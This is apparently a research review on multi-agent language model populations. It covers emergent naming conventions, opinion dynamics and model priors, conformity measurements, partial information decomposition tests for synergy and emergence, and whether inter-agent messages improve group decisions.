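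The agents worked only with text. Each received the names of 15 pictures in its prompt and then had to label the pictures. Each reproduced only 45% of the names correctly, even though they were in the prompt, so the two agents began to communicate with somewhat different vocabularies. In each turn, one agent named a picture and the other had to pick it out from several. The speaker couldn't see its current name for the picture, so it had to work one out from its names for the other pictures. The new name then replaced the old one in the speaker's vocabulary.

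The agents succeeded about 70% of the time in the first round, compared with 25% by chance. Over four rounds, their names became more systematic. In the most structured language, "su" stood for one, "pepi" for two and "pitite" for three. An agent could combine parts like these to name pictures that weren't among the original 15. Languages with more structure generalized better to those pictures.

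Because the syllables were random and differed between simulations, the training data couldn't have supplied the meaning of "pepi". The models may still have learned from that data that such experiments usually produce structured languages, as they do with human players. But the agents didn't just reproduce the human results. Their names grew longer, whereas those humans invent usually get shorter, and many became ambiguous. In the structured language above, for example, "ginupepi" meant two of the second shape in any color.

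It is less clear from the experiment whether the agents built the language together. Both started from the same vocabulary and used the same model, which always chose its most likely output, so they could have extended the patterns in similar ways without learning from each other. Success rose only to about 75%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Success was higher when the language was more structured, but a model's preference for regular patterns could have produced that structure. A good control would be a single agent that keeps relabeling the pictures from its own earlier names. If its language became just as structured, communication wouldn't be needed to explain the structure.

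A further study in Kouwenhoven (2025), *Collaborative meaning-making*, added 15 pairs of humans and 15 pairs of one human and one Llama-3 agent. Human, mixed and model pairs all learned to communicate reliably, and the mixed pairs' languages were more like those of humans than those of the model. The mixed pairs succeeded without sharing weights, which makes identical models a less likely explanation for success. But the partners did start with the same vocabulary. Swapping partners between simulations that started from the same words would show how much of each final language came from the pair that used it.

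## Did the group reach its consensus, or did the model already hold it?

The letters Q and M are equally good names, but agents often discuss questions where their model already favors one answer. If a group of agents agrees that the Earth isn't flat, each would probably have said so alone, so their agreement is weak evidence that they influenced one another.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes measuring how far an agent's opinion moves when a neighbor states a different one, and whether a group's final opinion depends on the opinions its agents started with.

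### How far one stated opinion moves an agent

Coupling gain, written γ, is how many points an agent's updated opinion moves for each one-point change in the opinion a neighbor states, on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that ignores its neighbor has a gain of 0, and one that adopts the neighbor's opinion has a gain of 1. To measure the gain, the experimenter shows the agent a neighbor's opinion of, for example, 20, repeats the run with 40, 60 and 80, and finds the slope of a line fitted to the agent's replies. This is a numerical version of replacing a message and rerunning the receiver.

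Yang measured how far a model's opinion rises when a neighbor's rises by one point. It rose by 0.43 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. The 95% confidence intervals are less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

As a control, Yang replaced the neighbor's opinion with an impersonal number. DeepSeek's coupling gain was 0.50 with the number and 0.47 with the opinion, while Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. Because the agents responded much the same way to both, Yang describes coupling gain as a response to evidence, not a specifically social response.

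In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) also found that small open models often adopt a repeated wrong answer even when it is attributed to no one. Six models answered a multiple-choice question, read six lines asserting the same wrong answer, then answered again. When the lines named no speaker, 66.5% of right answers became wrong. The figure was 57.4% when the lines were attributed to six numbered people and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors. Simply asking the models to double-check changed 10.3%.

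Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people accept what others say as evidence, from normative influence, in which they go along to be accepted. Hu and Qu think most of their effect is informational. Informational influence can't explain all of it, because in a smaller test models still changed 52.0% of right answers to wrong ones when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give extra weight to experts and treats this as a learned heuristic, since the models faced no social penalty for disagreeing.

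*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that models show normative as well as informational conformity. In one test, the prompt describes a speaker whom an agent's peers endorsed in the past, then introduces another speaker with the same shirt color. Shirt color isn't evidence about the question, so greater conformity to the new speaker would be hard to explain as informational.

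In a running group, the number an agent sees comes from another agent, so opinions do spread. But this influence may be only informational. An agent with a high coupling gain may be using its neighbor's number just as a clue to the right answer, whereas agents following a convention match others because they expect others to do the same.

### Starting groups from different opinions

Yang's second measurement builds on two classical models of opinion change. In the DeGroot model, agents repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back toward each agent's initial opinion. Yang adds a third pull, of strength η, toward an opinion p that the language model already favors:

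new opinion = γ × neighbors' average + η × p + (1 − γ − η) × own initial opinion

Suppose all agents have equal influence overall. Once opinions stop changing, the group's average m must satisfy

m = γm + ηp + (1 − γ − η)m₀

where m₀ is the initial average. Solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, with κ = η/(1 − γ)

If an experimenter starts several groups from different averages and regresses the final average on the initial average m₀, the slope is 1 − κ. The bias (the final average minus the initial one) is κ(p − m₀).

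For example, Yang asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, and the models' own answer was 71%. Suppose one group starts with an average answer of 15% and another with 90%.

| What determines the outcome | Group starting at 15 | Group starting at 90 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging alone (κ = 0) | Ends at 15 | Ends at 90 | 1 |
| Both equally (κ = 0.5) | Ends at 43 | Ends at 80.5 | 0.5 |
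| The model's prior alone (κ = 1) | Ends at 71 | Ends at 71 | 0 |

In the last row, one group rises by 56 points and the other falls by 19. These changes are easier to interpret when the model's answer is in the middle of the scale. On whether the Earth is flat, the model's answer is near 0, so the limit of the scale could also affect the result.

The slope and the bias are both necessary. If the model favors 50 and the groups' initial averages center on 50, the average bias is 0 even when the prior fully determines the consensus, but the slope is also 0. A slope of 1 with a bias of 10 would mean every group moved up by 10 points, which averaging can't produce.

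A slope of 1 with no bias doesn't prove that agents averaged their opinions, because a group whose members never change their minds gives the same result. An experimenter should also check that opinions within each group moved closer together. A slope of 0 shows that the starting opinions didn't matter, but to show that the model's prior replaced them, an experimenter should check that the final opinion matches the model's rating when it answers alone. Claude on its own rated the claim that the Earth is flat at about 2. Its groups started at an average of about 48 and had a slope near 0, so their bias should have been about −46 if they ended at Claude's own rating. Yang measured −46.2.

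The formula implies that the prior can have more influence when agents listen more to one another. With η = 0.1, κ is 0.12 when γ is 0.15, but 0.5 when γ is 0.8. This happens because putting more weight on neighbors leaves less for the initial opinions, while the prior pulls every agent the same way.

A single run can sometimes rule out averaging, because averaging never takes a group outside the range of its starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose an illness. Llama-3.1-70B agents often came to give the right disease a higher probability than any of them had at the start. Assuming that a hidden opinion also pulled on each agent let the researchers explain 44% of the variation in new runs, compared with about 5% without that assumption. For gpt-oss-20b, the same assumption made predictions worse.

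### Settled facts and debatable claims

The table shows the bias Yang measured for four of six claims, averaged over five runs.

| Claim about | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines being harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth being flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

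On debatable claims, the slopes were close to 1 and the biases close to 0, as expected if the groups were averaging. On settled facts, the prior largely determined the outcome for Claude and GPT-5.5. Yang says DeepSeek averaged on vaccines, but its bias was −6.5 with a margin of error of 1.8, so the prior probably had some effect. Gemini's groups averaged even on whether the Earth is flat. Gemini presumably has the right answer, so its groups may have averaged because it plays assigned opinions faithfully.

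The models also differed on the numerical facts. For the Earth's water, the slope was 0.00 for Qwen, 0.07 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, but 1.01 for DeepSeek and Gemini. For the percentage of water in the human body, Claude and GPT-5.5 both had a slope of 0.72, so the strength of the prior depended on the fact as well as the model.

Other studies found that priors also matter on debatable claims. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents exchange written statements for 80 rounds. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favor could turn against it. On veganism, opinions drifted toward approval. Averaging opinions correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. It did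 predict how quickly they would agree, which depended on how the network connected them. Interaction therefore affected the speed of consensus, but the prior strongly affected which opinion the agents reached.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) predicted a group's average opinion with up to 88% less error when their predictions included a pull toward one opinion for each model and topic (*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*). Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied two-agent discussions of 12 topics and found that the model's default stance explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor (*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*). Interaction mattered relatively more for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because their default stances had little effect.

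These studies used different models from Yang's, and their agents exchanged written arguments. Discussion length may also explain part of the difference. Yang's groups ran for only a few rounds, and in the models that changed their opinions most, agents built on their latest opinion instead of returning to their initial one. A small pull toward the prior can accumulate over many rounds. If each round moves a group 5% of the remaining distance to the prior, the starting opinion keeps 81% of its weight after 4 rounds but less than 2% after 80. A slope near 1 in a short discussion could fall close to 0 in a long one.

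### The re-reading of Chuang and colleagues

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and opinions from −2 (disagree) to +2 (agree), then had them write and read tweets in pairs. Over 15 topics, the groups ended at an average of −1.33 on false statements and +0.52 on true ones. Even when all ten agents started convinced that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3 on that claim.

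Yang argues that this result conflates averaging on debatable claims with the effect of a prior on settled facts. This criticism is only partly fair, because all 15 topics had a known answer. The study therefore included no debatable claims, which Chuang and colleagues listed as a limitation. In a control condition, agents that reported their opinions repeatedly without ever interacting also moved toward the truth, and the researchers attributed the consensus to an "inherent bias" in the model.

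Yang's evidence comes from new groups running on newer models, not from the original conversations. Gemini's groups showed no pull toward the truth, so that pull isn't universal. In the original study, when all agents began by denying a true statement about global warming, they moved only from −2 to −1.2, which suggests that the starting point can matter.

### Why one neighbor doesn't predict a group

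A model's coupling gain with one neighbor poorly predicted whether groups of its agents would agree. Yang had groups of six agents discuss a question in free text and measured how far apart their final opinions were. DeepSeek had the highest coupling gain, but its groups stayed divided, as did Gemini's and Qwen's, with final spreads of 59 to 76 points. Claude and GPT-5.5 had the lowest gains, but their groups nearly agreed, with spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points.

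The group discussions differed from the original test in two ways, and both affect susceptibility. When one neighbor gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. When five neighbors stated numbers instead of just one neighbor, Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's rose to 0.67.

Yang then measured how far a group arguing in free text moved an agent. This group susceptibility was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but at most 0.01 for the other three models. Across 16 models, the more susceptible ones ended with less disagreement (r = −0.70 between susceptibility and final spread, 95% interval −0.87 to −0.48). Susceptibility accounted for about half of the variation in spread. Mixtral-8x22B was susceptible, but its groups stayed divided.

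The measure probably worked because it closely resembled the situation it had to predict. But agents drawn to the same prior also end up close together, so a small final spread doesn't show why the agents agreed, and the slope test is still necessary.

Language models that are more susceptible to one neighbor may be less susceptible to a group, but the evidence is only suggestive. Over the 15 models with both measurements, the rank correlation was −0.48 (p = 0.07). Yang argues that any negative relationship would contradict theories that add up neighbors' influence, including DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen, but these theories allow a negative relationship across language models. For example, one model's susceptibility might rise from 0.1 with one neighbor to 0.5 with five, and another's from 0.4 to 0.45. The theories do imply that an agent moved by one neighbor should also be moved by several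 who agree, so DeepSeek's near-zero response to a group is hard to explain with them.

### What the experiment itself can decide

Instructions can also determine whether a group agrees. *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes six requirements for simulations that claim to reproduce human collective behavior:

- **Profile:** agents have different backgrounds, values or ways of thinking.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher supplies.
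- **Memory:** agents keep and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal control:** instructions don't prescribe the behavior under study.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't tell what the experiment is testing, which is also the concern in the data-leakage dispute.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on people, not just with a theoretical model.

Only 14 of the 576 studies in the audit met all six criteria. One of these, minimal control, is especially important for claims about consensus. In a rerun of a fake-news simulation, removing an instruction to show confirmation bias lowered the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. Instructions can also produce agreement: in a study by Yazici and colleagues, agents' opinions ended up about half as far apart when the prompt specified how much weight agents should give their own opinions.

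Meeting the audit's Profile criterion offers only limited protection against mistaking the model's existing answers for a group consensus. The audit counts the criterion as met if agents have just one kind of assigned attribute, such as an occupation. Chuang and colleagues' agents had different jobs, ages and political leanings, but they all ran on the same model and still converged toward its answers.

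Yang's coupling test would fail the interaction requirement because the experimenter writes the neighbor's opinion. The experimenter must do this to vary that opinion while holding everything else fixed, but it is also a reason to check the result in groups of agents that actually interact. When the PIMMUR researchers reran a herding study with an actual discussion in place of a summary of other agents' choices, the herding became weaker.

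*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how machine collectives behave in their own right, so researchers studying agents' own conventions don't need to match human data. An instruction that dictates the outcome would still undermine their conclusions. Even in a study that meets all six requirements, the consensus could come from the model's prior.

### Opinions and conventions

An opinion on a scale isn't an arbitrary convention. For example, 71% of the Earth's surface is water regardless of other agents' answers, so agents who agree on this figure aren't solving a coordination problem.

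*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) asked agents to agree on a number when none of them cared which. Agreement was unreliable even without disruptive agents, and larger groups did worse. Most failures came from groups stalling or running out of time. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo and Castellano, 2024) found that agents' tendency to follow the majority also weakens as groups grow, until coordination becomes practically unattainable. More capable models could coordinate in larger groups. How readily an agent follows five neighbors may therefore be a poor guide to how a population of thousands behaves.

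The slope test also needs care when agents choose between names. If groups that start with 30% of agents using M always end with everyone using Q, and groups that start with 70% always end with everyone using M, the slope is 100/40 = 2.5, because the groups amplify the majority instead of averaging.

If M wins from every starting share between 10% and 90%, the slope is 0, which suggests that the model's prior determined the outcome. M can still be a convention if Q would have lasted in a group that already used it, as Q did among Llama-3 agents in the naming game. In that case, the prior explains only why M usually wins.

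## Does the population carry information that no single agent carries?

Many of the measures described so far relate one agent's message to one other agent's behavior. These pairwise measures can completely miss patterns that exist only at the group level.

### Information that takes two agents

Suppose two scouts each see a random bit. The food is in the north if the bits differ and in the south if they match (an exclusive-or rule).

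| Scout A's bit | Scout B's bit | Food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | South |
| 0 | 1 | North |
| 1 | 0 | North |
| 1 | 1 | South |

A forager that hears from only one scout still has a 50% chance of picking the right site. If it hears from both, it always finds the food. Each scout's report therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the food's location, but the two reports together have 1 bit. The earlier forager that sometimes joined its scout and sometimes avoided it followed the same rule, with the food supply as the second bit.

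Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to separate such cases. It divides the information that two sources provide about a target into three kinds:

- redundant information, which either source provides alone;
- unique information, which only one of the sources provides;
- synergistic information, which the sources provide together but neither provides alone.

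*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two eyes. Information about color is redundant because either eye alone provides it, while some information about depth is synergistic because it requires both eyes.

For sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the parts add up as follows:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

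These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers need a separate rule for one of the unknowns, usually the redundancy. That rule then determines the synergy:

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red

With exclusive-or, neither bit alone provides any information about the output, so the redundancy is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. In less extreme cases, a rule that gives a higher value for redundancy also gives a higher value for synergy.

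Williams and Beer's own rule, I_min, measures how much each source reveals about each possible value of the target, takes the smaller amount for each value, and averages these amounts. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information (MMI), takes the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

### From one round to the next

To apply this to a group over time, researchers use the agents' current behavior as the sources and their later behavior as the target. They then divide up the time-delayed mutual information, I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊ℓ), which measures how well the agents' behavior in one round predicts their behavior ℓ rounds later. For two agents, PID splits it into four parts. Mediano and colleagues split each part into four again, according to whether the information is later redundant, unique to the first agent, unique to the second, or synergistic, which makes 16 parts.

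*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines a property of a group as emergent if it provides information about the group's future that no individual part provides. In one of the paper's examples, a row of bits changes at random, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) tends to persist. If parity stays the same 90% of the time, the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, although no single bit in the row provides any.

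This is called "causal" emergence, but with purely observational data the term means only that the group property helps predict what follows. Mediano and colleagues note that a stronger causal reading requires data from interventions, or at least measurements of every relevant variable.

### Three tests for groups of agents

Riedl (2025) turned these ideas into three tests in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In the formulas below, Xᵢ is agent i's behavior in one round, V is a signal describing the whole group, and a prime marks the next round.

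The pair test calculates the synergy in

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′)

for every pair of agents and takes the median. It doesn't require a group signal, but it misses patterns that involve more than two agents. In the parity example with ten bits, every pair would score 0.

The group-signal test asks whether the signal predicts itself better than the agents do separately:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

The parity example scores 0.53 bits. Rosas and colleagues showed that a positive score is sufficient for emergence under any of the usual redundancy rules. A negative score is inconclusive because the test subtracts shared information once for each agent that carries it. Suppose the next signal has two bits. All ten agents already carry one of them, and the other depends on the parity of ten private bits. If the current signal predicts both, the score is 2 − 10 = −8 bits, even though one bit is synergistic.

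*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding shared information back. In the example, the test subtracts the common bit ten times instead of once, so adding it back nine times gives the right answer of 1 bit. The drawback is that the correction needs a redundancy rule, which the original test does not need.

Because of this weakness, a population could have a strong convention and still score below zero. Once the agents have agreed on a name, any one agent's choice reveals everyone else's, so the shared name is redundant information.

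The triplet test measures how well three agents jointly predict the group signal, and how much they add to the best pair among them:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − (information from the best pair)

Riedl treats a high I₃ as a sign that agents' behavior is tightly coupled. I₃ could also be high because all three agents carry the same information, in which case G₃ would be 0. A positive G₃ means that no pair of agents carries all the information that the three carry together. This isn't necessarily synergy, because the third agent may have unique information.

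### A guessing game without messages

Riedl applied the tests to a game in which each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50 and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

Agents that all behave the same way usually fail. If the target is 237 and ten agents all guess 23, their guesses total 230, and if they all move up to 24, the total is 240. They would hit the target if seven guessed 24 and three guessed 23, but they cannot discuss who guesses which. In preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

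The main experiment tested 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to complement them.

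The third prompt thus calls for some of the behavior that the experiment was meant to detect. Under the minimal-control requirement in *The PIMMUR Principles*, results from this prompt would be weak evidence that agents develop roles on their own. They can still show whether a prompt makes agents coordinate.

### What the shuffles rule out

Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but removes the link between each agent and its guesses. If the real score is higher, the pattern depends on which agent made which guess, as it would if some agents specialized in guessing low. But this doesn't show that the agents adjust to each other, because an agent may guess low out of habit.

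The other shuffle breaks the timing, and Riedl describes it in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it preserves each agent's own behavior over time and disrupts the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them for all agents together, which would keep simultaneous guesses together but disrupt each agent's own behavior over time.

The difference is important because agents can score well without taking any notice of each other. Suppose two agents each repeat their last choice, high or low, 90% of the time. Each agent's current choice provides 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, and together they provide 1.06 bits. Both I_min and MMI count 0.53 bits as redundant, so the synergy is

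1.06 − 0.53 − 0.53 + 0.53 = 0.53 bits

Reordering blocks of two rounds would lower this to about 0.14 bits, so the real score would look significant. Shifting each agent's choices separately would leave it at 0.53 bits and correctly show nothing unusual.

The group-signal test has the same problem. If ten independent agents make normally distributed guesses, and each agent's guesses have a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next, Ψ is about 0.59 bits. This is synergy in the mathematical sense, because predicting a sum takes information about all its terms, but it doesn't show that the agents interacted.

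All agents also receive the same feedback, which can make their guesses move together. Riedl therefore subtracted the behavior of simulated agents that follow a strict binary search. This removes one predictable response to feedback, but language model agents could respond in other predictable ways. A further control would give each agent the feedback recorded in a different group with the same target. Those agents would see realistic feedback but couldn't affect one another, so any remaining synergy couldn't come from coordination.

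### Bins and estimators

The games were short, and about 23% ended before the tenth round, so finite-sample bias is a serious concern. To limit it, Riedl sorted guesses into two bins, roughly high and low, and added half a count to every possible combination. With two bins, the pair test has 16 combinations of current and next choices to estimate, compared with 81 for three bins.

Using fewer bins can distort the group-signal test. The proof behind the test assumes that the signal is a function of the parts as measured, but Riedl calculated the signal from the exact guesses and reduced each agent's guess to high or low. The agents may then seem to predict less than they do, which raises Ψ. Riedl also warns that two bins could inflate apparent synergy, and repeated the main tests with three bins.

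Another check replaced I_min with MMI and used a different bias correction. Riedl says MMI makes the synergy estimates more conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But under the formula for synergy, overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate for the same data.

### Results by prompt

The p-values in the table are from tests of whether scores were typically higher than in time-shuffled data. For every row except the last, Riedl first removed each agent's linear trend.

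| Test | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair test, two bins | Highly significant | Highly significant | p = 0.099 |
| Group-signal test, two bins | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Information from triplets (I₃) | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p < 0.001 |
| Triplet's gain over best pair (G₃) | p = 0.03 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Pair test, three bins | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.99 |
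| Pair test, three bins, binary search subtracted | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl concludes that all three prompts produced emergence, but only the instruction to think about others turned the agents into an integrated, goal-directed group. The best evidence for the second claim is that I₃ was clearly higher than in the shuffled data only with that instruction. Agents' guesses also differed from one another more consistently with personas than without, and most consistently when the instruction was added.

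The evidence that this was synergy is weaker. On the pair test, 18% of groups told to think about others had individually significant scores, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups. In the groups told to think about others, triplets added almost nothing beyond the best pair, which Riedl attributes to agents aligning in pairs. The instruction seems to have made groups more predictable, largely through information their members had in common.

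The last two rows show opposite results for which prompts produce synergy. Riedl prefers the analysis that subtracts binary search because it removes more of what agents would do without coordinating. That is reasonable, but a result with p = 0.025 that reverses under another analysis of the same games needs replication.

Only 3.5% of groups had a significant group-signal score individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The overall significance comes from combining groups, whose median score was 0.07 above the shuffled value. Some corrected scores were as high as 4.88, although a signal with two bins can't contain more than 1 bit. Such scores are possible only if the shuffled data scored far below zero, perhaps in games that ended after a few rounds.

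The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. In the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but each was more strongly associated with success when the other was high (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both shared goals and complementary roles. The experiment did not test whether a group does better than a single agent.

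### Weaker models and a model that got stuck

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. Each cell lists the results for the plain prompt, the persona prompt and the instruction to think about others, in that order.

| Model | Groups that found the target | Pair test, p | Group-signal test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 0.25, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.23, 0.07 |
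| Llama-3.1-70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 0.11, 0.01, 0.20 | 0.002, 0.001, 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 0.006, 0.19, 0.003 | 0.22, <0.001, <0.001 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | <0.001 in all three | 0.05, 0.01, <0.001 |

Most groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents, the smallest model, swung between totals that were too high and too low without reaching the target. Yet the agents differed consistently from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, depending on the prompt. A group could therefore have agents with different habits and still miss the target, because those habits also had to combine to give the right total.

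Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory. For example, an agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and fail to consider that the others' guesses had changed. Riedl added an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once. This helped, but it also gave agents a reason to keep making the same guess, which can raise the pair score without any coordination. Qwen3's very strong results on that test may partly reflect the added instruction.

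### Coordination without communication

Even if the synergy came entirely from agents adjusting to one another, it would show coordination, not communication. The agents sent no messages, so the tests can't show whether they would have understood or used any. Their only connection was the feedback, which combined everyone's guesses into "too high" or "too low".

To study communication, an experimenter could use two agents' messages as the sources and a third agent's choice as the target. If the third agent needs both messages, as with the two scouts, CIC can still detect each message's influence, provided that the experimenter holds the other agents' messages fixed along with the rest of the situation.

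### Should claims of emergence rest on decomposition?

Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026) that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely for their claims to be compared. One researcher may mean that a team beat its best member, while another means that parts of a network interact. They propose that a system's behavior should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They apply this criterion to the internals of language models, to groups of agents, and to teams of people and AI.

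They don't think every study has to calculate a full decomposition, which becomes impractical with six or more sources. Simpler measures can be enough if researchers say which kind of information the measures capture. This advice is useful for studying populations of agents because people describe both agreement and division of labor as collective behavior, although agreement is mainly redundant and division of labor can be synergistic.

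A major objection is that the amount of synergy depends on the rule used to measure redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) had already argued that I_min doesn't fully capture redundancy. The best-known problem arises when a target copies two independent bits. I_min assigns the bits 1 bit of shared information about the target, although they have nothing in common.

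The two agents that ignore each other are a noisy version of this case:

| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each agent | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min or MMI | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| BROJA, which finds no redundancy between these agents | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0 |

The choice of rule thus determines whether the pair test finds any synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources.

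A better rule may not settle the matter, because some desirable properties conflict. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no rule that works for every number of sources can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part non-negative and handle copied sources the way critics of I_min wanted. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) found a similar conflict using only properties modeled on those of ordinary mutual information.

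There are two good replies to the objection. First, a positive score on the group-signal test doesn't depend on the choice of rule, though the problem of independent agents remains. Second, Sas and colleagues say that different rules tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice, and researchers can check this on their own data by trying several.

Riedl and Rosas's reporting guidelines require redundancy rules that are different enough to disagree. They cite Riedl's use of both I_min and MMI as a robustness test, but Liardi and colleagues group these two rules as closely related, and both fail on independent sources. BROJA would be a more informative check. It handles only two sources at a time, but the pair test needs no more than that.

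## Do the messages help the group decide better?

Messages can strongly influence a group without improving its decisions. To find out whether they help, an experimenter has to compare the group's results with and without them.

### What a message is worth

The value of a message is the expected payoff of the receiver's best choice with the message, minus the expected payoff of its best choice without it:

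value = Σ p(m) maxₐ E[u(a) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

where u(a) is the payoff of action a. Suppose the forager earns 1 if it finds the food and 0 if it doesn't. With two equally likely sites, guessing earns 0.5 on average. Following a scout that is right 90% of the time earns 0.9, so the scout's word is worth 0.4. A perfectly accurate word about something irrelevant, such as the weather in another country, is worth 0 because the forager's best choice stays the same.

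By this definition, no message has a negative value, because a receiver that chooses well can ignore it. Actual receivers can choose badly, though. A forager that trusts a scout that is right only 10% of the time finds food 10% of the time, so the scout's word lowers its success rate by 0.4. The word influences this forager as much as a reliable scout's word would. A forager that knew the scout's record would go to the other site and raise its success rate by 0.4.

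A message that is usually right can still make decisions worse. Suppose the food is in the north 80% of the time and in the south otherwise, and the scout is right 70% of the time wherever the food is. The scout's message carries about 0.08 bits of information about the food's location, but it can't improve a forager's choice, because the food is still more likely to be in the north even after the scout says "south". A forager that always follows the scout finds food 70% of the time, compared with 80% if it ignores the scout and always goes north.

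A message's value also depends on what the receiver already knows. In the exclusive-or example, one scout's report is worth 0 to a forager that has heard nothing else, but 0.5 to one that already has the other scout's report.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, scored individual messages in a similar way. Their teams had to pick the best of four options, and each agent saw only part of a table of ratings. A message's score is how much it raises the probability of the right option, in bits, given what each teammate already knows. A rating that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates scores 2 bits (1 bit each), and repeating a rating that everyone knows scores 0. This score can differ from the message's value, because a higher probability may not change anyone's choice. A true statement can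 also lower the probability for a while, such as when an agent starts by sharing the best option's only poor rating, so Chen and colleagues didn't penalize such statements.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

In a hidden-profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, all members of a group get some of the same facts, which favor a wrong option, and each member also gets facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by pooling these private facts, so messages that convey them are valuable by design.

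*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example with four agents and three destinations. All four know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river's level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Neither the river's level nor the dam release rules out the bridge by itself, so the first agent to mention one may seem to add little.

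People also find such tasks hard. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that, across 65 studies, groups talked more about shared facts than private ones and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups with complete information.

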